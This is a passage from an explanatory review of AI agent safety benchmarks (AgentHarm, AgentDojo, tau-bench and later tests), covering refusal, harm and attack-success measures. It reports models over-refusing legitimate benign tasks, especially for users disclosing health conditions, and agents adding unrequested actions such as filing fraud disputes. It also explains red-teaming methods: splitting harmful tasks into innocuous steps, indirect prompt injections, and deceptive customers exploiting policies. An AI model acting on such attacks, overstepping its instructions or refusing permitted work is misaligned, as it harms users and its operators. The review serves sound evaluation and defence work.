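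Andriushchenko and colleagues also rewrote some of the tasks as chat requests that need only a text answer. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of these requests but only 50.0% of the matching agent tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95.5% and 88.6%, respectively. A developer who tests refusals only in chat would therefore overestimate how often the same model refuses when it has tools.

### How newer models score

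In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) ran 176 AgentHarm tasks on models from late 2025. The table gives the results for plain requests, in percent.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harm score | Benign tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.3 | 5.5 | 27.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.6 | 10.2 | 19.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.9 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.3 | 16.0 | 11.4 |
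| DeepSeek 3.2 | 47.7 | 38.9 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.2 | 51.8 | 0.0 |

GPT-5.2 refused 48.9% of the harmful tasks, the same share as GPT-4o in 2024, but its harm score was 10.1%, compared with 48.4% for GPT-4o. Its average score on the tasks it did not refuse was therefore at most about 20%. It scored 62.3% on the benign twins, so lack of skill doesn't explain the low harm score. GPT-5.2 may have skipped the harmful steps or replaced them with harmless ones, which the refusal judge would not necessarily count as a refusal. GPT-4o occasionally did this in the original study, for example by writing a post against self-harm when the user had asked for one encouraging it. DeepSeek 3.2 had a similar refusal rate to GPT-5.2 but a harm score almost four times as high, a difference that refusal rates alone would not show.

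A short jailbreak, similar to the one from 2024, now has very different effects on different models. It eliminated DeepSeek 3.2's refusals and raised that model's harm score to 85.3%. GPT-5.2's harm score rose to 23.7%. With the jailbreak, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused more often and its harm score fell to 4.3%, perhaps because it detected the jailbreak and treated it as a sign of bad intent.

Developers have also used AgentHarm in their own reports. In November 2025, xAI (2025) reported answer rates of 14% and 4% for two versions of Grok 4.1. Five months later, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported a 30% violation rate without jailbreaks, while the same model violated the policy in almost none of the chat tests. This model still showed the gap between chat and tool use seen in 2024.

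Tests of later models still have trouble separating safety from lack of ability. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen on harmful tasks and matching benign ones. At high reasoning effort, GPT-6.1-sol took the harmful action in only 0.2% of runs, but it also ran out of steps in 94.7% of the harmful runs and 74.7% of the benign ones, often circling between the same few pages. *SEAM* therefore does not treat the 0.2% as better evidence of safety than the 3.6% the model recorded at low effort. Claude Opus 5.5 took no harmful actions at low effort and left fewer than 1% of its runs unfinished, so its zero is stronger evidence of safety.

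Even the refusal rate can include failures of ability. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts refusals of AgentHarm prompts by the reason the model gives, because a general judge may count "I don't have the tools for this" as a refusal. Such a model might comply once it has the tools. Empty replies can also be mistaken for refusals. In *FUSE*, Claude Opus 4.5 withheld 23% of answers, but only 3.5% were explicit refusals and the rest were empty. Its expected harm is 58.3 if the empty replies count as safe and 73.0 if they don't.

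### Using the benign twins to measure over-refusal

An agent that refused every task would get a perfect harm score of zero, but it would fail the benign twins. These detect excessive refusal better than random ordinary tasks would, because they resemble the harmful tasks in topic and tools. For example, a travel agent that refuses to message passengers about a fake prize should still message them about a cancelled flight.

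In 2024, models almost never refused the benign counterparts of the harmful tasks. Yildirim found that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of them, so part of its low harm score came from caution that also affected legitimate users. This trade-off varies between models. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had nearly identical harm scores, but GPT-5.2 refused 11.4% of the benign tasks and Claude Haiku 4.5 19.3%.

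Over-refusal also depends on who seems to be asking. Yildirim put a short description of an ordinary office worker before each request, and Claude Opus 4.5's refusals of benign tasks rose from 27.8% to 38.1%. Adding a sentence that disclosed a mental health condition raised them to 46.0%. Its refusals of harmful tasks rose only from 94.3% to 95.5%, so almost all the added refusals were of legitimate requests. An agent that remembers its users could treat them differently, and a test without user profiles would miss this.

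Refusing a twin is not always a mistake. Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question when an agent should act in a person's place, especially if the recipient of a message cannot tell that a machine wrote it. Some twins also keep suspicious features of the originals, such as an anonymous marketplace that sells crafts instead of drugs. Before counting refusals as errors, a team needs to decide which twins its agent should complete.

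Other tests now report both compliance with harmful requests and over-refusal. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) scores thirteen models on unsafe completion, benign completion and over-refusal across whole trajectories, and separately counts failures that come after a refusal. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) does not list AgentHarm, but it reports that Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of harmful or dual-use requests on xAI's own cybersecurity tasks and refused none of the benign ones. OpenAI also had to check that training against attacks did not make its models too cautious (see the later section on GPT-Red).

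### Writing the tests for one particular agent

AgentHarm's tasks are written for its own tools. The travel company's agent, for example, has no tool for searching criminal websites, and the benchmark has no tasks about refunds. In *Agent vs. Agent*, Kulkarni, Wu and colleagues (2025) at Amazon Web Services addressed this mismatch with two programs. AgentHarm-Gen reads descriptions of an agent's tools, then writes imitations of them, harmful tasks that use them and code to grade the results. Red-Agent-Reflect attacks the agent with those tasks and revises each prompt based on what went wrong.

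The team built 174 tools for apps such as email, shopping and payments, and generated 71 tasks for them. They added 44 tasks from AgentHarm, for a total of 115. Each prompt got up to four attempts, including two revisions, and the best score counted. The table shows average harm scores before and after the attack, with refusal rates in brackets.

| Target | AgentHarm tasks | Generated tasks |
|---|---|---|
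| GPT-4o | 0.62 → 0.83 (30% → 16%) | 0.02 → 0.45 (97% → 39%) |
| o4-mini | 0.20 → 0.52 (75% → 43%) | 0.01 → 0.13 (97% → 80%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 → 0.86 (14% → 2%) | 0.02 → 0.13 (94% → 80%) |

Kulkarni and colleagues describe the 0.86 as "86% success", but it is an average that includes partial credit, not the share of attacks that reached their goal. The AgentHarm column also takes the best of the four versions of each task, even for the scores before the attack, which is one reason GPT-4o starts at 0.62 here, compared with 48.4% in the original study.

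Successful revisions usually split the harmful task into steps that each looked harmless, and they told the agent which tools to use. This made the agent more willing to comply, but it also supplied some of the competence that AgentHarm is supposed to measure. The attacker could also see the grading code, which a real criminal could not. The scores therefore apply to a well-informed attacker who already knows how to do the task and wants the agent to carry it out.

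The team leaves benign versions of the generated tests to future work. Without them, the 97% refusal rate on the first attempt could mean that the agent can tell harmful requests from benign ones, or that it tends to refuse any request involving those tools.

*SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, also starts from the agent's definition but does more to vary the test cases. For each risk category, a model lists specific bad outcomes that the agent's tools make possible, such as leaking a password. It then writes several test cases for each outcome, referring to the earlier ones so that each new case takes a different route. The danger may come from the user or from content the agent reads, which the AgentDojo section covers. With 16 test agents, four risk categories per agent, six outcomes per category and five cases per outcome, this produced 1,920 seed cases.

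The seed cases covered an average of 28.4 different sequences of tool calls per agent and category. Cases generated in one step covered 15.6, and a fixed benchmark covered 5.8. But most of the advantage over the fixed benchmark came from having more cases. When Zhou and colleagues cut their set to the benchmark's size, the average fell to 6.6.

An attacker model then rewrites the cases that the agent refused, using the record of what the agent did in earlier attempts. With DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) as the attacker and GPT-5 mini as the target, three successive rewrites that used this record succeeded on 45.6% of the refused cases, compared with 34.2% for three independent rewrites. Red-Agent-Reflect's results include no such comparison, so some of its gain may come from making more attempts.

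Running a model of that size against every agent is expensive, so the team trained a smaller one, Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. They had DeepSeek-R1 reason under four fixed headings and trained Qwen3-8B on 1,950 of its successful attacks. They then used reinforcement learning to reward attacks that worked and kept to the original goal. The table gives ASR@3, counted per scenario and only for cases the agent initially refused.

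| Attacker | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 25.9% | 25.5% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.6% | 52.2% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 49.7% | 54.3% | 64.3% |

The small attacker also wrote about a third as much text as DeepSeek-R1. The two performed about equally well when DeepSeek-R1 used the same four headings, so the training gave the small attacker the large model's skill but did not improve on it. The small attacker did worse than DeepSeek-R1 against agents whose tools were all new to it, as a company's unusual tools would be.

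The trained attacker succeeded on 78.1% of all seed cases against GPT-5. Based on the two rates, about half of the cases must have succeeded before any rewriting. Some of these may not be misuse. In one example, a user asks the agent to email the user's own social security number to a friend. Zhou and colleagues treat sending it as a leak, while a quality evaluator might treat it as a completed task. Someone has to confirm that the outcome in an automatically written test is really forbidden, just as Foundry's customers have to confirm their list of prohibited actions.

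### Scoring the request and the response separately

In cybersecurity, the same request can come from an attacker or from someone defending a network. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the data company Scale handles this. A grader first rates how harmful the request is, before seeing the reply, because a dangerous answer makes an innocent question look malicious. The grader then rates how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply.

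The two ratings together set the severity. If a user asks for help checking their own code and the model returns a working scanner, the finding is rated medium. The same scanner is a critical finding if the user named a target. Scale also writes four versions of a topic to check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. A model fails if it refuses a legitimate request. AgentHarm's benign twins apply the same principle, but with only two levels of risk.

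In September 2026, Scale tested six models on 1,849 human-written prompts. A language-model judge counted a response as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst model, which had open weights, produced violations on 44% of prompts. Every closed frontier model was below 16%, and the best two were below 1%. These rates alone do not show whether the best two also refused legitimate requests.

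Scale sells red teaming to AI developers, companies and public bodies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need it. The prompts were also single messages that called for a written answer. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing the model as a coding agent that can run its own code and having experts judge what it builds, so that the score would also reflect the model's ability.

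### Do imitation tools and blunt requests distort the results?

AgentHarm's simulated tools make crimes easier to commit than they would be in reality. The search tool finds a forger at once, no website requires identification, and every email gets an answer. The default instructions tell the agent to assume that replies arrive immediately. A high harm score therefore overstates what the agent could achieve outside the test, which is why Andriushchenko and colleagues call the tasks "proxies" for harm.

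The blunt wording has the opposite effect, because real criminals have every reason to hide what they want, and an agent that refuses an openly malicious request may help with a disguised one. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) gave eight models offensive security challenges and recorded whether they detected signs of a real production system. Six of them refused at most 5% of the time. One of the six, Claude Opus 4.5, never refused, although it refused 94.3% of Yildirim's harmful tasks. Security professionals do such work legitimately, so not every acceptance was wrong, but Opus 4.5's refusals depended on how obvious the harm was.

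These two errors don't cancel out, because one concerns ability and the other willingness, and nobody knows their relative size. AgentHarm's scores therefore cannot be read as the probability that real misuse succeeds. The benchmark's defenders can reply that it is mainly meant to test refusals and the attacks on them, and that openly harmful requests leave little doubt about what the agent should have done. Comparisons between scores are also more reliable than the scores themselves. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same easy tools with and without the jailbreak, so the tools cannot explain why its harm score rose from 13.5% to 68.7%.

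The reply is convincing when a model fails, because an agent that carries out an openly criminal request has a problem whatever the tools were. It is less convincing when a model passes, particularly since most of the tasks have been public since 2024 and developers have had time to train against them.

More realistic tests also have drawbacks. *ANCHOR* (2026) tests agents that work through a computer's command line. One judge reads a record that includes the files the agents create, then gives both a refusal verdict and a harm score from 0 to 100. This record captures more of what a criminal could use, but a single misreading can affect both the verdict and the score. AgentHarm's narrow checks were designed to prevent this.

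## AgentDojo: measuring hijacking and task success in the same run

In an indirect prompt injection, the user is innocent, unlike in AgentHarm, where the user is the attacker. Even a failed injection can hurt the user if the agent abandons their request. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that checks in the same run whether the agent obeyed the planted instruction and whether it finished the user's task. It has since become the standard test in research on indirect prompt injection.

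### Pairing a task with an attack

AgentDojo simulates four workplaces: an office with email and a calendar, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each has invented data and working tools. The first version had 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same workplace produced 629 test cases. A later version has 949.

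AgentDojo places attack text only where an outsider could plausibly write, such as in an email or on a web page. For each user task, it also lists the tool calls that a correct run needs, so that the attack text can be put in something the agent has to read. Otherwise, an agent could pass by never opening the email.

Two short programs score each run. One checks whether the agent completed the user's task by comparing the workplace before and after the run and reading the agent's reply. The other checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved, for instance by looking for a sent email that contains a stolen code. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided a language-model judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

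Judges can also be wrong about whether an attack worked. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) used a judge to guide an automated attacker, then compared the judge's verdicts with those of AgentDojo's checking programs. The judge saw only the agent's first response. It caught every real success, but only 52% of the successes it reported against the small model Qwen3-4B were real, and only 29% of those against GPT-5. In many of the false positives, the agent began to follow the attack but did not complete it.

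### Four ways a run can end

Suppose a user asks the agent to read a client's email and add the proposed meeting to the calendar. The email actually comes from an attacker, and it also tells the agent to forward a login code from the inbox to an outside address. AgentDojo has one measure for runs without an attack and two for runs like this one:

Benign utility = user tasks completed with no attack present ÷ all user tasks

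Utility under attack = test cases where the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effect ÷ all test cases

Targeted ASR = test cases where the agent achieves the attacker's goal ÷ all test cases

With one attempt per test case, the targeted ASR is the same per attempt and per scenario. The run can end in four ways.

| Meeting added? | Code forwarded? | Counts towards utility under attack? | Counts towards targeted ASR? |
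|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | No | No |

The two runs in which the agent forwards the code get the same scores, but the run that also adds the meeting is probably more dangerous, because the user sees the expected result and has no reason to investigate.

If the agent neither adds the meeting nor forwards the code, the run counts towards neither measure. The agent may have noticed the attack and stopped, or it may be bad at using calendars. Benign utility helps distinguish these explanations. If the agent normally completes the same task without an attack, the attack probably caused the failure.

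### An incapable agent can look secure

An agent that does nothing has a targeted ASR of zero and a benign utility of zero. Some of the agents that Debenedetti and colleagues tested in 2024 came close. The table gives their results in percent for one fixed attack, a message written to look like an urgent note from the user. The last column is 100 minus the sum of utility under attack and targeted ASR. It gives the minimum share of cases in which the agent served neither the user nor the attacker.

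| Model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Targeted ASR | Neither (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 25.4 | 25.1 | 1.0 | 74 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9 | 34.7 | 8.4 | 57 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6 | 52.5 | 11.3 | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2 | 51.2 | 33.9 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 69.0 | 50.1 | 47.7 | 2 |

A low targeted ASR can reflect a lack of skill as well as resistance to attack. Command R+'s targeted ASR was about one-fiftieth of GPT-4o's, but it completed only a quarter of the user tasks, with or without an attack, so it probably also lacked the skill to complete many of the attacker's. Claude 3 Opus is a better example of resistance because it was nearly as capable as GPT-4o and the attack succeeded less than a quarter as often.

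Testers can check for this problem by giving the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary request. If the agent cannot complete the task even then, its failure under attack is little evidence of security. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) uses this method to estimate a ceiling on attack success, by counting the scenarios in which the agent completes the attacker's task at least once in 50 direct requests.

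AgentDojo's programs also give no partial credit. One attacker goal in the travel agency was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker. GPT-4o often did one of the two but never both, so the ASR for that goal was 0%. Partial credit like AgentHarm's would have recorded some of the harm.

### What defences cost ordinary users

Debenedetti and colleagues also added defences to GPT-4o. One defence, which repeated the user's request after every tool call, cut the targeted ASR from 47.7% to 27.8% and raised benign utility from 69.0% to 85.5%, perhaps because the reminder kept the agent on task.

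Two other defenses had almost the same ASR but very different effects on users. A detector stopped the agent whenever it flagged a possible injection. This reduced the ASR to about 8%, but utility under attack fell from 50% to 21% because every alarm, true or false, ended the user's task. A filter instead made the agent choose its tools before it read any outside content. The ASR was 7.5%, and utility under attack rose to 56%. Many user tasks only required reading, so the agent had no tool that could carry out the attacker's goal. In 17% of the test cases, however, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack.

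More recent defences place stricter controls on the agent's actions. Damianakis and Psounis tested three of them. Their automated attacker, AutoPI, had already found injections that worked on an undefended agent using the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B. They added each defence to an agent using the same model and replayed one successful injection per scenario, once and without changes. The comparison covers 351 scenarios in the three workplaces that all three defences support, or about 90% of the scenarios there, because AutoPI had succeeded in nearly all of them.

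| Defence | Approach | Injections that worked again |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | Limits the agent's privileges | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | Combines changing rules with isolation of injected text | 2.6% |
| ROPE | Enforces policies based on where content came from | 8.3% |

The defences lowered benign utility by 18 to 32 percentage points. If the travel company added one of them and one in 1,000 customer requests involved an injection, then over 1,000 requests the defence would prevent at most one hijacking and cause 180 to 320 ordinary tasks to fail. The defence could be worthwhile if a hijacking might empty the company's bank account, but probably not if it would only produce a bad hotel recommendation.

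The replay gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve against these defences. AutoPI generated the injections for an undefended agent and could not revise them after a defence blocked them. Each scenario also got only one attempt with one injection, although the original search had made hundreds. A real attacker could start with the same replay and keep trying, and so would break at least as many scenarios.

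Damianakis and Psounis report that the attacker in *AutoDojo* (2026), which rewrites its injections in response to failures, also succeeded less than 10% of the time against each of the three defences. That makes the defences more credible than the replay alone does, but a stronger attacker might still succeed more often.

### When the safer agent is also more useful

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) reports results in which safety and usefulness rise together. The agent it tests helps run a computer network. It reads a ticket, alert or log and chooses one of six simulated tools. The injected text is meant to make the agent change the network without approval or reveal the network's internal structure. The table shows some of the results, in percent, for 80 attack scenarios on three small models.

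| Defence | Unsafe actions | Useful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5 | 16.7 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 25.6 | 72.7 |
| Second model call to check the action | 10.0 | 84.6 |
| Configuration tool blocked outright | 5.0 | 94.2 |
| Policy gate | 0.0 | 99.2 |

The policy gate is ordinary software that compares a proposed change with the approval records. A fake approval in a ticket has no effect, because the gate does not read the ticket.

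The two columns depend on each other because both score the same action. The test allows only one action, so an agent that makes the attacker's change cannot also investigate the fault. The columns add up to between 94% and 100% in every row, so "useful" is nearly the same as "not unsafe". In AgentDojo, by contrast, an agent can take many steps and serve both the attacker and the user.

"Useful" is also a lower standard than AgentDojo's utility, because fetching the logs counts as useful even if the fault remains. When the gate blocks an action, the software replaces it with a safe one, usually fetching the logs, and the benchmark scores the replacement. The gate blocked 82.5% of the proposed actions, which, added to the 16.7% that were useful without any defence, gives 99.2%. The gate's whole gain therefore came from replacements that the agent had not chosen. The operator is still better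 off with logs than with an unauthorised change, but the 99.2% is not a rate of completed tasks and cannot be compared with AgentDojo's figures.

Shayoni and colleagues also included ten scenarios in which a network change had genuine approval. Blocking the configuration tool outright stopped the change in all 30 runs, while the gate allowed it in all 30. The two defences scored similarly on routine tasks (96.7% and 98.3% useful actions) because those tasks did not need the blocked tool. A test without approved changes would therefore have made the outright block look almost as good as the gate.

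The gate's perfect safety score depends on attackers being unable to alter the approval records. None of the attack scenarios had a valid approval, so a correctly written gate would stop every unauthorised change. The score confirms that the gate works as designed, but it doesn't show how it would perform with the incomplete or outdated records that a real company is likely to have.

### Why a fixed list of attacks misleads

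In the original AgentDojo results, the attack success rate against GPT-4o depended heavily on how the injection was worded. Three wordings succeeded in only 3.7% to 5.7% of cases, while the urgent-note wording succeeded in 47.7%. Picking the best of the four for each case raised this to 57.6%. A tester who had only the first three would have concluded that GPT-4o was fairly secure. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is easy to build a defence against any one attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add new attacks.

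Many developers nevertheless tested their defences only on known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. The study used adaptive automated attackers and a competition with over 500 human participants. The table shows the results for three defences on AgentDojo.

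| Defence | Approach | ASR, fixed attacks | ASR, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside content | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on sample attacks | 2% | 96% |

Reminders like Prompt Sandwiching improved GPT-4o's utility in 2024, so the technique may still be worth using, but it doesn't stop a determined attacker. Many successful attacks presented the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task, so reminding the agent of that task did not help.

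A fourth defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time without the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, the outside content must have caused them. An attacker that knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one that knew how it worked succeeded 95%.

These adaptive figures are best read as the share of scenarios broken after a long search, so part of the increase comes from making more attempts. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power and let some of them see the confidence score of the detector they were attacking. They caution against using the figures to rank the defences, because the test conditions varied. They claim only that a defence is not robust if it fails against any of these attackers.

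One objection is that few real attackers have such advantages. Damianakis and Psounis, who also use a generous threat model, note that an outsider rarely knows the details of the target system and risks detection with every failed attempt. This objection is weaker when the attacker can practise. Anyone can buy access to a popular commercial agent and refine an attack on their own account, but a company's internal agent is harder to reach.

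Hofer and colleagues adapted two automated jailbreak methods, GCG and TAP, to AgentDojo and found that attacks work much less well when they are developed on a model other than the target. GCG needs access to the model's internals and adjusts strings of characters around the attacker's request. TAP needs only the model's replies. An attacker model writes several injections, a judge scores the agent's responses, and the attacker model develops the most promising injections further. The team selected 80 pairs of user task and attacker goal, ran each method four times, and tested every resulting injection six times.

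TAP succeeded in about 45% of attempts against Qwen3-4B, and GCG in 24%. When the team reused GCG's successful injections on other models, 22% to 36% of attempts worked on larger Qwen models, but fewer than 2% worked on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A fixed list of attacks usually consists of ones that worked on some earlier model, so a low score on it may show only that the new model differs from the earlier one.

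TAP could also attack GPT-5 directly. When it looked for one injection that would work across many tasks, it succeeded in only 4.7% of attempts but broke 30% of the pairs at least once. When it wrote a separate injection for each pair, it succeeded in almost the same share of attempts, 4.5%, but broke only about 14% of the pairs, a difference that the rate per attempt alone doesn't show.

The strength of the attacker mattered even more. When Hofer and colleagues replaced the attacker model, GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5 mini, the success rate of the general-purpose injections against GPT-5 fell from 4.7% to 0.4%. The method and the target stayed the same, so the lower rate doesn't mean the agent was safer. An adaptive test with a weak attacker can therefore give false reassurance too. Nasr and colleagues found that their automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while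 the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

Results from 2026 show that a fixed attack can hide how much two current models differ in safety. Damianakis and Psounis ran AgentDojo's urgent-note attack once per scenario. It succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios on Qwen3.6-35B and 4.1% on Claude Haiku 5.5, so both looked much safer than GPT-4o had in 2024. The best adaptive attacker on each model succeeded in 84.1% of scenarios on Qwen within 41 attempts, but only 6.2% on Haiku within 529 (a later section compares the attackers). The Haiku figures come from a sample of 97 scenarios, so 6.2% is six successes, but the gap between the models is far too large to be due to chance.

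Where the tester plants the attack can also change the ranking. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on AgentDojo, placing identical attack text either in a tool's output, as in the original benchmark, or in the description that tells the agent what the tool does. Gemini 3 Flash followed the attack in 8.8% of cases when it was in the output and 74.6% when it was in the description. GPT-4.1 showed the reverse, with 54.9% for the output and 6.8% for the description.

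Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 changed order between the two tests, compared with about 39 expected if the two rankings were unrelated. Some of the swaps probably involve models with very similar scores, because testing only the output understated the worse of the two rates by a median of just 1.4 points. But for Gemini 3 Flash, it understated that rate by 65.8 points.

The relevant result depends on what an attacker can change. If the travel company writes all its own tool descriptions, an outsider can reach the agent only through content such as hotel reviews, so the first test applies. If the company connects its agent to other suppliers' tools, it needs both tests.

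## Customer-service agents: completing tasks without breaking rules

AgentDojo's attacker is an outsider who plants text where the agent will read it. A customer-service agent also faces pressure from its own customers, who ask for refunds and changes that company policy forbids, whether unaware of the rule or hoping to get around it. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), from the company Sierra, introduced a widely used quality test for such agents. IBM researchers later adapted the test to attack them.

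### A simulated customer and a written policy

τ-bench ("tau-bench") has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. A language model plays the customer, following hidden instructions that give it an identity and a goal, such as returning a water bottle and exchanging an office chair for the cheapest version. The agent has the company's written policy and tools that read or change a database of orders or reservations.

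When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one outcome that fits both the policy and the customer's wishes. It also searches the agent's messages for facts the customer needed, such as the amount of a refund. The agent has to pass both checks.

Some τ-bench tasks require the agent to refuse a request. In one, an airline customer wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids, so the agent should decline and offer to cancel and rebook. If the agent makes the change anyway, the final database doesn't match the expected one and the run fails. τ-bench therefore catches many unsafe actions, but it records them in the same way as ordinary mistakes, such as exchanging an item for the wrong chair. Like other end-state checks, it can also miss violations. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could get full marks after issuing a return without the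 explicit customer confirmation that the policy requires.

An agent can score well without using the policy. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, the retail score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, but the airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8% because the airline's rules are harder to guess. A good retail score is therefore weak evidence that an agent would follow an unusual rule, such as the travel company's $100 refund limit.

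### Succeeding every time

Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, the chance of success in all k trials. If the agent completes a task in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The tester then averages over the tasks. Suppose the travel agent changes a booking correctly in three of four trials. Its pass^1 is 75%. Its pass^2 is 50%, because three of the six possible pairs of trials contain only successes, and its pass^4 is zero.

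ASR@k counts an attack as successful if it works at least once in k trials, so an attack that works in one of four trials has an ASR@1 of 25%, an ASR@2 of 50% and an ASR@4 of 100%. Each figure is 100% minus the earlier figure for the same k, because the agent resisted the attack in three of the four trials. If a "pass" means resisting the attack, pass^k and ASR@k always add up to 100%.

GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single try, but fewer than 25% on all eight tries. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed about 2% all eight times. GPT-4o must therefore have completed some tasks reliably and others hardly ever. A company could use the results for each task to decide which requests to leave to the agent.

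### Newer versions and recent scores

Sierra has since made the test harder. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added telephone support, in which the agent must guide a customer who also has tools. *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, added voice calls and a bank with 698 internal documents for the agent to search.

The original tasks have become much easier for current models, and some of the remaining failures come from flaws in the tasks. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were invalid, for example because the customer's instructions didn't say which of several payment cards to use. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.1% on 41 valid airline tasks and 27.8% on six invalid ones.

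They also found that τ-bench discarded trials in which the agent kept returning empty or malformed output. The small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 93.3% on the airline tasks under that rule, but 28.7% when these trials counted as failures. A team that compares agents on τ-bench should check how many trials the score leaves out.

The bank tasks are still difficult. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, the best model in March 2026, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of them on one try and 9.3% on all four tries. GPT-5.5 later raised these figures to 37.4% and 20.6%. Many models carried out the right actions and then added others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the task called only for a replacement card. This is the same kind of error as the travel agent's unrequested refund. Sierra reports that the best score on voice calls rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, compared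 with about 85% for the best models working in text.

The simulated customer is another source of error. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for real ones. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found that the simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message. The agent then had no chance to act, and some runs passed by accident.

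### When the customer tries to cheat

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) turned τ-bench into a red-team test called τ-break. The IBM team ran an agent that had not been given the policy on all 50 airline tasks and looked for actions that were not in the correct solution. They checked these by hand and kept 20 tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden. They got another 30 scenarios from the retail tasks by adding a rule that the agent must authenticate the customer before sensitive actions.

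An attack succeeds only if the agent carries out the specific forbidden action. An agent that gets confused and does nothing may fail the original task, but the attacker gains nothing.

The team's attacker, CRAFT, divides the work among several language-model roles. One finds the parts of the policy that apply, a second plans the deception, a third lists facts to withhold, and a fourth talks to the agent. The deception usually relies on a false or hypothetical premise.

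The main baseline is τ-bench's original simulated customer, who asks for the same forbidden action but has no plan for getting it. The tools and policy are also the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the customer's intent to deceive. The table shows the airline results as percentages, with GPT-4o as both customer and agent and four attempts at each of the 20 scenarios.

| Customer's approach | ASR per attempt | ASR@4 |
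|---|---|---|
| General-purpose jailbreak | 35.0 | 50.0 |
| Plain request | 42.5 | 60.0 |
| Repeated insistence | 47.5 | 65.0 |
| Attempt to override the agent's instructions | 47.5 | 70.0 |
| Emotional pressure | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| CRAFT | 70.0 | 85.0 |

GPT-4o broke the rule in 42.5% of attempts when the customer simply asked, and deception raised this to 70%. Most of the weakness was therefore present without deception, and a quality test could have found it. The general-purpose jailbreak succeeded less often than a plain request, perhaps because it made the customer look suspicious. Nakash and colleagues observed that attacks usually failed once the agent recognised the malicious intent.

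CRAFT's success depended on its knowledge of the policy and its planning. Without the role that reads the policy, its success rate fell from 70.0% to 55.0%. Without the role that plans the deception, it fell to 46.6%, close to the rate for a plain request. Nakash and colleagues describe withholding information as important, but removing the list of facts to withhold lowered the rate only to 67.5%. Each figure comes from only 80 attempts, so that 2.5-point drop could be due to chance.

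The success rate per attempt can understate an attack's effect. Against DeepSeek-V3, CRAFT raised this rate only from 52.5% to 53.8%, but it raised ASR@4 from 70% to 85%. The deceptive customer's successes were spread across 17 of the 20 scenarios, compared with 14 for the plain customer.

The shop's simple authentication rule held up better. GPT-4o never broke it for an ordinary customer, and CRAFT got GPT-4o to break it in 2.5% of attempts. Against Qwen2.5, however, CRAFT succeeded in 31.7% of attempts, and in 46.7% of scenarios it succeeded at least once in four attempts.

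The team tried three defences, all of which changed only the text the agent received. Adding an instruction that the policy outranked the customer's wishes helped little. Repeating the whole policy before each step worked better, and repeating only the relevant parts worked best. Even with the best defence, CRAFT's ASR@4 averaged above 80% across five agents.

τ-break leaves out legitimate requests, so a team that adds one of these defences should also run the original τ-bench to check for over-refusal.

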